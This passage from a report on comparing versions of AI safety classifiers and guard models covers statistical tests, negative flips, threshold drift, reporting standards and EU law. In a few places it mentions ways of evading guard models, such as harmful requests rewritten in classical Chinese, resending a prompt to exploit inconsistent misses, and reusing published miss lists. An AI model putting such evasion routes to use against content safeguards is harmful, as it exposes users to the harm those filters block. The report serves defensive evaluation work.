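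With thresholds set for a looser false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was at least double the target in five of the 18 cells, compared with ten at the stricter target. This is a problem for operators of live filters, who usually want a low rate.

The results for the first group probably overstate the problem for most operators, who would rarely switch a chatbot from a base model to an instruction-trained one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the contrast between them may not be due to the kind of update. But three of nine in the second group is still a lot, and "3" to "3.1" looks like a minor upgrade. Ordinary guard models read text rather than another model's activations, but they can have the same problem if the developers retrain the classifier and an operator keeps the old threshold. Shire and Kim left successive Llama Guard releases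 out of their main comparison because the harm categories had also changed.

### Updates that nobody announces

An operator who downloads a classifier knows when it changes, but one who uses a hosted service may not, because its developers can replace the model behind the same web address. The best-documented case is the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored text for toxicity since 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close at the end of December 2026.

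Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested Perspective's stability on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web texts. The set's creators had scored it with Perspective by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts in February 2023. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper describes this as a 49% reduction, but the reduction calculated from its counts is 46%.

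These figures show that Perspective scores from 2020 aren't comparable with those from 2023. Without human labels, they don't show whether Perspective improved, because it may have stopped flagging harmless text or started missing toxic text.

Researchers had been comparing such scores without knowing it. HELM, a public comparison of language models, used Perspective to measure how often each model produced toxic text, and kept the old scores when it added new models. When HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 of them, and 24 moved in the ranking, including an OpenAI model that rose from 35th place to 23rd.

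The same problem can make a new method look better than it is. Researchers who propose a way to reduce toxicity often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers and score only their own method's outputs. Later versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, so the newest method had an advantage. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of UDDIA, a method from late 2022, a few months after its release, and the average of the highest toxicity score per prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

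Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective API. They accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, since slurs and coded language change, but object that it did so without providing changelogs or letting users stay on an older version. Jigsaw did publish model cards and advice on thresholds, but a card is of limited help if it doesn't identify the model that produced a given score. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore old texts, so Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts.

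Developers of safety classifiers face a similar risk when a language model labels their validation set. If they labelled one set with last year's model and another with this year's, two versions could get different scores because the labels changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score and keeping a fixed control set. Developers would rescore the control set whenever they add a result to a comparison, and rescore everything if the control set's results have changed.

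Operators of a hosted classifier can use a control set in the same way. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, suggests measuring the share of requests on which two versions decide differently. For Bielik Guard, that share would be at least 25 in 3,000, or 0.8%, since version 1.1 flagged 25 fewer prompts. Someone can then read the requests that were decided differently and check whether each change is a fault.

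### What can change between versions

The table lists the changes that can distort a comparison, and the figures that remain comparable if nothing else has changed.

| What changes | Figures it distorts | Figures that remain comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the test items | All | None |
| Share of harmful items | Precision, F1, accuracy | Recall, false positive rate, AUC |
| Weighting of categories or languages | Every average over them | Results for each category or language |
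| Policy or harm categories | All | None, unless someone relabels the items under one policy |
| Model or service that supplies the labels | All | None, unless the developers label both sets again with the same one |
| Threshold | Recall, false positive rate, precision, F1, accuracy | AUC |
| Scores, while the threshold stays the same | Recall, false positive rate, precision, F1, accuracy | AUC, and recall after resetting the threshold to the same false positive rate |
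| False positive rate at which developers measure recall | Recall | AUC |
| Denominator of the false positive rate | False positive rate | Recall, precision |
| Kinds of input the classifier accepts | Recall, F1 and any other figure that includes the new inputs | Results on inputs that both versions accept |
| Choice of benchmarks in the card | Averages over benchmarks | Results on benchmarks that appear in both cards |

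## How should two versions be compared?

A fair comparison runs both versions on the same items, with the same labels and policy, and counts the items whose outcome changed. Two recall figures alone can't show whether the new version is better, even when both come from the same validation set.

### Running both versions again

The developers first freeze the items, labels and written policy. The rest of the set-up also has to stay the same, including the prompt template and, for a classifier that reasons, the effort setting. The developers then run both versions on every item and save one row per item, with its label, both scores and both decisions.

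Rerunning the old version is better than copying the results from its card, because published results for the same model often disagree. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 public results for AI models. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Rerunning usually costs little. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) rescored 4,324 items with a new version of a safety judge called Jev for 14 US cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset.

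### McNemar's test

Suppose the old version catches 340 of 400 harmful prompts and the new one catches 352. Recall has risen from 85% to 88%. Here are two ways this could have happened:

| | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions catch | 336 | 312 |
| Only the new version catches | 16 | 40 |
| Only the old version catches | 4 | 28 |
| Both versions miss | 44 | 20 |
| Recall, old and new | 85%, 88% | 85%, 88% |
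| Exact p-value | 0.012 | 0.18 |

The test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In the first column, 20 outcomes changed and only 4 went against the new version. The probability of 4 or fewer heads in 20 tosses is 6,196 / 1,048,576, or 0.0059. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.012. The spreadsheet formula is `2*BINOM.DIST(4,20,0.5,TRUE)`. In the second column the split is 40 to 28, which is not unusual for 68 tosses.

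A model card has to give the number of prompts the new version newly catches and the number it newly misses, as well as the recall of both versions, because different combinations of these numbers can produce the same two recall figures.

Addagada reports that Semalith's recall on HEx-PHI, a set of 296 harmful prompts, fell from 0.916 in version 1.3 to 0.885 in version 1.4, a net loss of nine prompts. If version 1.4 missed nine prompts that version 1.3 had caught and caught none that version 1.3 had missed, p would be 0.004. If those counts were 20 and 11, p would be about 0.15. Sometimes the net change is enough to rule out a significant result. Semalith gained four prompts on the standard part of HarmBench, and even if version 1.4 lost none there, p would be 0.125. Even when all the changes are in the same direction, the exact test gives a p below 0.05 only if at least six items changed.

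Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several variants of the test. They preferred the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, because the exact test is too cautious. The mid-p value would be 0.007 for the first column above and about 0.15 for the second. The choice of variant matters mainly in borderline cases. In one example from Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, two language models differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions, and the usual approximation gave p = 0.049 while the exact test gave 0.054. Readers who have the two counts can apply whichever variant they prefer.

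All the variants assume that the changed items are independent. If the 16 newly caught prompts all use the same jailbreak template, they are closer to one change than to 16.

The same reasoning can reduce labelling. An item that both versions flag, or both pass, adds equally to their counts whatever its true label, so it can't affect the difference between them. Developers comparing versions on real traffic need labels only for the messages on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 1% of 100,000 messages, 1,000 labels are enough to count the harmful messages newly caught and newly missed, and the false alarms gained and lost. The annotators shouldn't know which version flagged which message. This method doesn't measure either version's recall, because nobody counts the harmful messages that both versions passed.

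### Overlapping intervals

The 95% Wilson intervals for recall are 81% to 88% for the old version and 84% to 91% for the new one. These intervals overlap, and they are the same in both columns of the table. A reader who took overlap to mean "no real difference" would dismiss the first result, which has a p-value of 0.012.

This rule is wrong even for two separate samples. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household surveys on maternal and child health, explains that p is below 0.05 when two intervals don't overlap, but can also be below 0.05 when they do. If both estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 3.92 standard errors (2 × 1.96). The difference is significant at the 0.05 level once it exceeds 2.77 standard errors (√2 × 1.96). Intervals that just touch give a p-value of about 0.006.

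The rule is even worse when both versions classify the same items. An unusually easy set of prompts raises both recall figures, and most of that increase cancels when we subtract one from the other. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), which compares models on patients' descriptions of their symptoms, notes of its own results that separate intervals don't account for how often two models agree on the same rows.

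A card should instead give an interval for the difference itself. If b items are newly caught and c newly missed out of n, the approximate 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The 3-point gain has an interval of 0.8 to 5.2 with the few changes in the first column and −1.0 to 7.0 with the many changes in the second.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Among the harmful prompts, the few-changes column has 4 negative flips and the many-changes column has 28.

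Operators often build around a classifier's weaknesses. Suppose an operator has added a keyword filter that catches all 60 prompts the old version missed, so that nothing harmful in this set gets through. After the upgrade, the 28 newly missed prompts could get past both the classifier and the filter, even though the new classifier has higher recall. People also adapt to the systems they use. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that an AI system's advice is reliable for elderly patients. An update that makes the system more accurate overall but less reliable for those patients could lead to worse decisions. The same could happen with a moderator who has learned which flags to trust.

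*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, both had an accuracy of 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the images. This implies that switching from one to the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of images with no gain in accuracy. Replacing a much older network with a far more accurate one still caused negative flips on 3% of images.

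Flips are also common when language models are updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied pairs of successive open models. From Llama 3 to 3.1, accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose by 4.8 points, but the new model failed 85 of the 1,047 problems that the old one had solved. On a harder multiple-choice test, 25% to 29% of the old model's correct answers became wrong in each of five updates, although four of them raised accuracy. Many of those lost answers may have been lucky guesses, since the old models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

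A language model that grades search results is a closer parallel to safety classification. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders better than version 3.1, but wrongly graded 5.7% of the items that version 3.1 had graded correctly.

A flip rate depends on its denominator. Yan and colleagues divide by all items, while Sheng and Lu divide by those the old model got right. The 85 maths problems are 8.1% of the 1,047 that the old model got right, but 6.4% of the full set of 1,319. A card can avoid confusion by giving the count and both totals.

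Yan and colleagues also suggest comparing the number of flips with the number that would occur if the two versions' errors were unrelated. In the 400-prompt example, that number is 400 × 0.85 × 0.12, or about 41. Four flips are 10% of this and 28 are 69%, so a new version with 28 flips behaves almost like an unrelated classifier.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalized the new network for departing from the old network's outputs, with extra weight on images the old network had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. If bad labels caused some of an old safety classifier's mistakes to be counted as correct, the new version would learn to repeat them.

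Some losses are harder to find because nobody wrote down the behaviour that users relied on. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) checked whether chatbots still met requirements after updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found that performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't state. An operator can probably best notice such changes by reading the newly missed and newly flagged items.

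### Matching the false positive rate

A new version can catch more harmful prompts simply because it flags more of everything. Suppose the developers also test both versions on 1,000 acceptable prompts:

| Version | Threshold | Harmful prompts caught, of 400 | False alarms, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | As shipped | 340 | 20 |
| New | As shipped | 352 | 50 |
| New | Raised to match the old false positive rate | 338 | 20 |

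At the shipped thresholds, the new version catches 3 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 3 percentage points more of the acceptable ones. In 10,000 messages, of which 1% (100) are harmful, the operator would catch 3 more harmful messages and wrongly flag 297 more acceptable ones. The gain disappears when both versions are compared at the same false alarm rate, so the new version is no better at telling harmful prompts from acceptable ones.

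A card needs both comparisons. Operators can use the first to see what will happen if they install the new version with its default settings, and the second to see whether the model itself has improved. The developers should run McNemar's test on the harmful and acceptable prompts separately. If they combined the prompts in a single test of accuracy, the result would depend on how many of each kind they happened to include.

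Addagada gives a real example of the trade-off between recall and false positives shifting between versions. Semalith 1.3 was trained on nearly 14,000 additional examples of attacks and harm to regain recall. Its false positive rate on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot conversations, was 47.4%, compared with 35.0% for version 1. Addagada attributes this to a decision boundary that shifted towards flagging, and advises operators sensitive to such false alarms to adjust the threshold or stay on version 1. Comparing the versions at the same false positive rate would show how much of the regained recall remains after that adjustment.

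The matched threshold is an estimate, so any interval for the difference in recall should come from a bootstrap that re-estimates both thresholds in each resample.

Operators can also check the false positive rate themselves after an update. Shire and Kim tested a method that estimates the new rate from the average and spread of the scores on stored acceptable prompts. In their first group of updates, it raised an alarm in 91.8% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved. A rule based on changes in AUC caught 1.9% of cases of the same kind. They also cite a more convenient solution by Berlin, in which a security detector's scores are recalibrated at each release so that a given threshold keeps the same false positive rate. This would let operators upgrade without changing their settings.

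A classifier that outputs only a label has no threshold to match, so the card can report the changes in recall and false positive rate side by side. Operators can then weigh these changes by how serious each type of error is for them and how common unsafe content is in their traffic.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

Developers sometimes release a version because it is faster or cheaper, and want to show that it hasn't lost accuracy. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show this. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models used as evaluators, recommends treating such results as "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than as no effect.

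In a non-inferiority test, the developers set a margin, the largest loss they would accept, before seeing the results. They then calculate the interval for the difference between the versions and check that it excludes losses larger than the margin. Suppose the new version catches 338 of the 400 prompts instead of 340, with 10 newly caught and 12 newly missed. The difference is −0.5 percentage points, with an interval of −2.8 to 1.8, so the new version passes with a margin of 3 points but not with one of 2. If 40 prompts were newly caught and 42 newly missed, the difference would be the same, but the interval would run from −4.9 to 3.9 and the new version would not pass with either margin.

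The margin should depend on the consequences of a loss in performance. If 1% of a million messages are harmful, a 3-point drop in recall means missing 300 more harmful messages.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a release rule of this kind at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that updated its guard model six times in the spring of 2026. A version can go live only if its F1 is at least 95 on the threat that prompted the update and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The rule covers every earlier threat, but it uses the measured F1 rather than a confidence bound, so a small test set could hide a larger loss. It also compares each version only with its immediate predecessor, so six updates could each lose 5 points on the same threat and pass, for a total loss of 30. A second check against a fixed reference version would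 prevent this. Losses didn't build up this way at Sangfor, where F1 on the first new threat, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth.

### How many items a comparison needs

The number of harmful prompts needed to detect a difference depends on how many outcomes change. Kotawala's formula, written in terms of the share of changed items s and the true difference d, is

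n = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. For recall, the results are:

| True difference | 5% of items change | 10% change | 17% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 149 | 306 | 526 |
| 3 points | 428 | 864 | 1,475 |
| 1 point | 3,917 | 7,841 | 13,335 |

In the 400-prompt example, 5% of the outcomes changed in the first column and 17% in the second. If the developers tested each version on a different sample, they would need about 2,030 prompts per version to detect the same 3-point difference. Across 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that testing both models on the same items reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15.

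Even so, 11 of those 40 comparisons had too few items for a difference of the size observed, including all seven where the models were within 2 points of each other. Comparisons need more items when the items are related. In another benchmark, two models differed by 6.6 points, and 432 independent questions would have been enough. But the difference was concentrated in a few subjects, which raised the requirement to 13,621. A gain that comes mostly from one harm category would raise the requirement in the same way.

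### Testing many categories

Llama Guard 3 has 14 harm categories. If performance in every category is the same in both versions and the developers test each category at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is up to 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. A model card that highlighted only that category would be misleading.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.012 in one of 14 categories becomes 0.17. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 14, the next by 13 and so on, and raises any adjusted value that falls below the one before it to match. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* used Holm's method on four comparisons. In one, 17 items favoured one model and 6 favoured the other, giving a p-value of 0.035.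 This was the second smallest of the four, so Holm's method multiplied it by 3, and the result, 0.104, was no longer significant.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real changes harder to detect. With 14 categories and Bonferroni's method, each category needs about 1.8 times as many items to have the same chance of detecting a real change. If developers name one main comparison in advance, such as overall recall at a matched false positive rate, that comparison needs no correction.

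Claiming an improvement should require stronger evidence than investigating a possible decline. If a card claims that the new version is better at detecting fraud, the difference should remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But if self-harm recall drops with an uncorrected p-value of 0.03, the developers should read the newly missed messages before release, because a false alarm would take them an afternoon to check and a real decline could hurt users.

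### Fixed and refreshed test sets

Everything so far assumes a fixed validation set, which gets worse with age. Attackers invent new techniques that it doesn't contain. Its items leak into training data, either because someone published them or because the developers study the errors and collect similar examples. Good classifiers also approach a perfect score, after which the set can't distinguish between them. For example, if two versions each miss at most 5 of 400 prompts, their results can differ on at most 10.

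*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used language model benchmarks, 29 of which had this last problem to a high or very high degree. Age was only part of the reason, since the share was 54.5% for benchmarks over five years old and still 42.9% for those under two.

Addagada found that adding HEx-PHI prompts to the training data raised overall recall by 3.7 points, but couldn't use them in version 1.3 because all 296 were in the validation set. Leaving them out was the right decision because it kept the validation results reliable, even though it left a known weakness in the classifier.

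Replacing the items solves these problems but breaks the series, because a change in the score could come from the classifier or from the new items. The remedy is an overlap. Whenever the developers introduce a new set, they run the old and the new version on both sets. The results from Ming and colleagues make this possible for Sangfor's guard model. They ran every version on six public benchmarks and on new sets for the six threats that emerged during the period. Averaging their F1 scores gives:

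| | Six public benchmarks | Six new threats |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| After six updates | 86.8 | 97.9 |

Between versions, the F1 of Sangfor's model rose by 1.5 points on the old material and 39.6 points on the new. If Sangfor had tested each version only on the set that was current at the time, F1 would have appeared to rise by 12.6 points, from 85.3 to 97.9. The 39.6-point gain needs careful interpretation because the team chose new threats that had slipped past the version then in use. It shows that the updates fixed known failures, while the 1.5-point gain is better evidence about the kinds of harm the model already handled.

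An overlap is possible only while the old version is still running, and operators of a hosted service can't keep it running themselves. The developers should therefore run the overlap before they retire the old model. They can also replace a validation set gradually, for instance a quarter of the items per release, and report results for the retained and new items separately.

### Two published series

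The paper that introduced model cards includes a sample card for Perspective's toxicity classifier. In it, Mitchell and colleagues compare versions 1 and 5 on the same synthetic sentences, made by inserting different identity terms into fixed templates. They use pinned AUC, which measures how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments about one group when those comments are mixed with comments about others. Version 1 did poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5's results were much more even across terms.

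The sentences differ only in the identity term, so the card isolates the fault that users had complained about. But its results, like ordinary AUC, don't show an operator how many harmless comments about gay people either version would flag. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments.

*Poly-Guard*, a benchmark that Kang and colleagues also published as GUARDSET-X, offers a much larger comparison of 19 guard models, including four generations of Llama Guard. On Instagram's policies, which cover 23 risk categories, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first generation to 0.605 for the fourth. The largest gains were in areas that early versions hardly covered, such as misinformation (0.045 to 0.692). F1 for hate speech, a common category, peaked at 0.777 in the third generation and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. Kang and colleagues conclude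 that newer guard models cover more risks but don't reliably improve on common ones, and they recommend reporting results for common and newly covered risks separately.

The first half of that conclusion depends on the choice of policy. Instagram belongs to Meta, which also makes Llama Guard. In the benchmark's main table, Llama Guard 4 has a higher F1 than Llama Guard 2 in all three social media columns but a lower one in all nine others. Some of those declines are misleading too. About half of the benchmark's items are harmful, so the false positive rate is roughly 2R/F1 − 1 − R, where R is recall:

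| Domain | F1, version 2 | F1, version 4 | Recall, version 2 | Recall, version 4 | Implied false positive rate, version 2 | Implied false positive rate, version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media messages | 0.497 | 0.621 | 36% | 55% | 10% | 22% |
| Finance | 0.646 | 0.585 | 83% | 61% | 74% | 47% |
| Law | 0.622 | 0.566 | 87% | 66% | 92% | 67% |
| Code generation | 0.510 | 0.390 | 36% | 29% | 5% | 20% |

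These rates are approximate, especially if the published scores are averages over categories. In law, both versions flagged acceptable items about as often as harmful ones, and version 2 has the higher F1 only because it flagged nearly everything. In finance, version 4 was slightly better at separating harmful items from acceptable ones, despite its lower F1. Version 4 did get worse at code generation, where it caught fewer harmful items and raised about four times as many false alarms.

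## Which standards and laws ask for these figures, and what are the objections?

Medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting diagnostic tests since 2003, and these tests sort patients into positive and negative much as a safety classifier sorts messages. Standards for AI evaluations are newer and mostly voluntary. The two main European laws on the subject mention accuracy but don't require a confusion matrix.

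### Diagnostic tests in medicine

*STARD 2015*, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report. One is a cross-tabulation of the test's results against the true diagnosis, which is equivalent to a classifier's confusion matrix. A similar guideline for dentistry, *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, requires the same table so that readers can check the reported measures and combine studies.

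STARD also requires authors to justify the cut-off for a positive result and state whether they fixed it in advance. They must report their intended sample size and how they arrived at it, so that readers can see what precision they were aiming for and whether they recruited enough patients.

A flow diagram shows what happened to participants between recruitment and analysis. For a safety classifier, it would start with all the prompts the developers collected and show how many they removed as duplicates, how many they dropped because annotators disagreed, and how many the classifier failed to process. Excluding items can change the results. The first invented classifier caught 80 of 100 harmful items. If it had produced no usable answer for 5 of the 20 it missed, and the developers left those 5 out, recall would rise from 80% to 84% (80/95), although all 5 would have reached a user if the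 system lets unclassified messages through.

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended the list to AI after consulting more than 240 people. The new guideline has 40 items, 14 of them new and 4 revised, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that works through it. Authors have to report who labelled the data, what experience those people had, and whether the share of positive cases matches what they expect in use. A card for Llama Guard 3 written to this standard would have had to explain why about 43% of its English test responses were harmful.

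The list can reveal omissions even when authors don't correct them. In *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* attached to one preprint, the researchers noted where they had reported most of the items but left blank the lines for the intended sample size, the error analysis and the availability of data and code.

TRIPOD+AI, a guideline from April 2024, covers models that predict a diagnosis or a later outcome. Under it, even a paper's abstract should give the number of participants, the number who had the outcome, and performance with confidence intervals. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be a headline result such as "recall 90% (83% to 94%) on 100 harmful items".

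### Do authors follow the guidelines?

The journal *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, checked 42 of its studies from 2015 and 72 from 2019. These are some of the items that matter most for safety classifiers:

| STARD item | Equivalent for a safety classifier | Reported in 2015 | Reported in 2019 |
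|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-tabulation of results | Confusion matrix | 10% | 19% |
| Accuracy estimates with their precision | Recall and false positive rate with intervals | 50% | 65% |
| Intended sample size and its basis | Planned numbers of harmful and acceptable items | 7% | 4% |
| Flow diagram | Items collected, dropped and scored | 21% | 50% |
| Cut-off, its reason and whether fixed in advance | Threshold and how the developers chose it | 45% | 49% |
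| Whether those making the diagnosis knew the test result | Whether annotators saw the classifier's decision | 21% | 26% |
| Handling of unclear test results | Handling of unusable answers | 17% | 6% |

On average, studies reported 15.1 of 29 items in 2015 and 16.3 in 2019. The increase in flow diagrams is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.003). The apparent doubling of cross-tabulations, from 4 studies to 14, could easily be chance with so few studies (p is about 0.16). Stahl and colleagues had no comparison journal, so reporting might have improved even without the journal's encouragement.

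Other studies have found similar results. Bossuyt and colleagues cite 1.4 more items being reported (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2) after the first STARD list of 2003. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported 66% of the items on average, and only five mentioned following STARD.

*Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared 214 abstracts on orthopaedic prediction models from the 18 months before the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline appeared with 308 from the 18 months after. The share with confidence intervals fell from 18.7% to 16.6%. The share that gave the number of outcome events rose from 36.0% to 44.5%, but this rise might be due to chance (p = 0.06). These results are early, because one person rated all the abstracts and many of the later studies were probably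 under way before the guideline appeared.

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies. It found that the machine-learning studies met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items, and that none of the 53 fully reported a sample size calculation. Nearly all the studies date from 2020 and 2021, before TRIPOD+AI was published, so the 28.4% doesn't show whether authors ignore it. But 16 of the 53 said they followed the original TRIPOD guideline, and only 7 supplied a completed checklist.

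If safety classifier developers respond to a voluntary checklist as medical researchers have, we should expect them to add an item or two.

### Technical standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification for classifiers, ISO/IEC TS 4213, in 2022. It defines the confusion matrix and the usual metrics for classifiers with two or more categories, and describes significance tests for comparing classifiers, including McNemar's. A developer who followed it would have most of the methods needed for a good model card. ISO has been working on a successor that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation. Compliance is voluntary, and ISO charges for the document.

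In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduced free draft guidance with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. This guidance is also voluntary. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, about designing evaluations for a particular purpose.

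A report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) is the most useful of these documents for a card's statistics. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions (NIST, *New Report*). The same distinction applies to recall. In the earlier example with many changes, the new version caught 352 of 400 harmful prompts instead of 340. If both versions always give the same answer to the same prompt, the new one is certainly better on those 400. But the p-value was 0.18, so there is little evidence that it is better on prompts of this kind in general. A card that reports "improved recall" should state whether the improvement is on the tested prompts or on similar prompts in general.

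Keller and colleagues also recommend a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. On data from 22 language models, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. For a safety classifier that reasons before it answers, this could show whether a recall of 83% means that the classifier always misses the same 17% of harmful prompts or that it sometimes misses almost any of them. An attacker can exploit the second kind of error by resending the same prompt.

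Some official guidance leaves out much of what safety classifiers need. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover adversarial tests of safeguards, even automated ones, or how to interpret results.

Evaluation Cards, the June 2026 proposal by Reuel and colleagues, collects published results automatically and marks what is missing, instead of asking developers to fill in another form. It traces each score to a benchmark, subset and metric, so a reader can tell whether two scores with the same benchmark name measure the same thing. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length.

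Evaluation Cards is less useful for comparing classifiers because it flags a disagreement whenever two organisations' scores differ by more than 5%, regardless of the number of items. Suppose the 5% means percentage points, and two organisations test the same classifier, whose true recall is 90%, each on its own set of 100 harmful prompts. Their results would differ by more than 5 points about one time in five by chance. With 10,000 prompts each, a 2-point difference would be strong evidence that the tests really differ, but it would not be flagged. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold ignores sampling variation, but they could fix this only for results published with the number of items, and preferably with the counts.

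### European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers to declare that level and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. Neither article prescribes a metric, a sample size or a confidence interval.

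Most safety classifiers fall outside these articles. The Act counts a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has one of a list of uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. Filtering a general chatbot's messages is not on the list. If a classifier is part of a high-risk system, for instance because it screens a recruitment assistant's answers, the provider of that system has to declare the system's accuracy and needs information from its suppliers. The Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to provide it, but exempts most components released under a free and open-source licence. Several of the best-known guard models are free to download, but not all of their licences would qualify for the exemption.

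The Act as adopted in 2024 set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The current dates are in the Act's latest consolidated text.

The Digital Services Act is more directly relevant because it covers content moderation. Its Article 15 requires online services to publish regular reports on their moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language, which is valuable because an average can hide large differences between languages, as it did for Llama Guard 3. The duty applies to the platform that uses a classifier, not the developer who publishes it, and most micro and small companies are exempt.

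The law doesn't define accuracy or error. In traffic with 1% harmful posts, the first invented classifier would be right 94.9% of the time, so a platform could report an error rate of 5.1%. Readers would not learn that the classifier misses a fifth of harmful posts or that six out of seven flags are wrong.

A platform could instead report how many automated removals it reversed after complaints. Suppose it removes every post that the classifier flags, which comes to 57,500 out of a million, and 49,500 of those were acceptable. If 5% of the users whose acceptable posts were removed complain, and the platform restores all their posts, it reverses 2,475 removals, or 4.3%. The true share of wrong removals is 86%. The indicator omits the users who didn't complain and the 2,000 harmful posts that the classifier passed. Wei and colleagues developed their method of sampling by score to give the Digital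 Services Act's indicators a sounder basis, and the four counts from such a sample would supply what both figures omit.

### Would fuller disclosure do harm?

Several objections to fuller cards apply mainly to publishing the test items, while the figures that readers most need are counts.

One objection is that published results can help attackers. They can reuse the prompts in a list of misses, or target a category with low recall. The overall counts are much less useful to them. Anyone can download an open classifier, run 100 harmful prompts through it and estimate its recall to within about 6 percentage points, so withholding its counts mostly hides them from honest users. Developers of a hosted classifier have a better case for withholding results by category, because they may notice and block someone who sends hundreds of harmful prompts. They could give those results to customers in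 confidence, or publish them after fixing the weakness.

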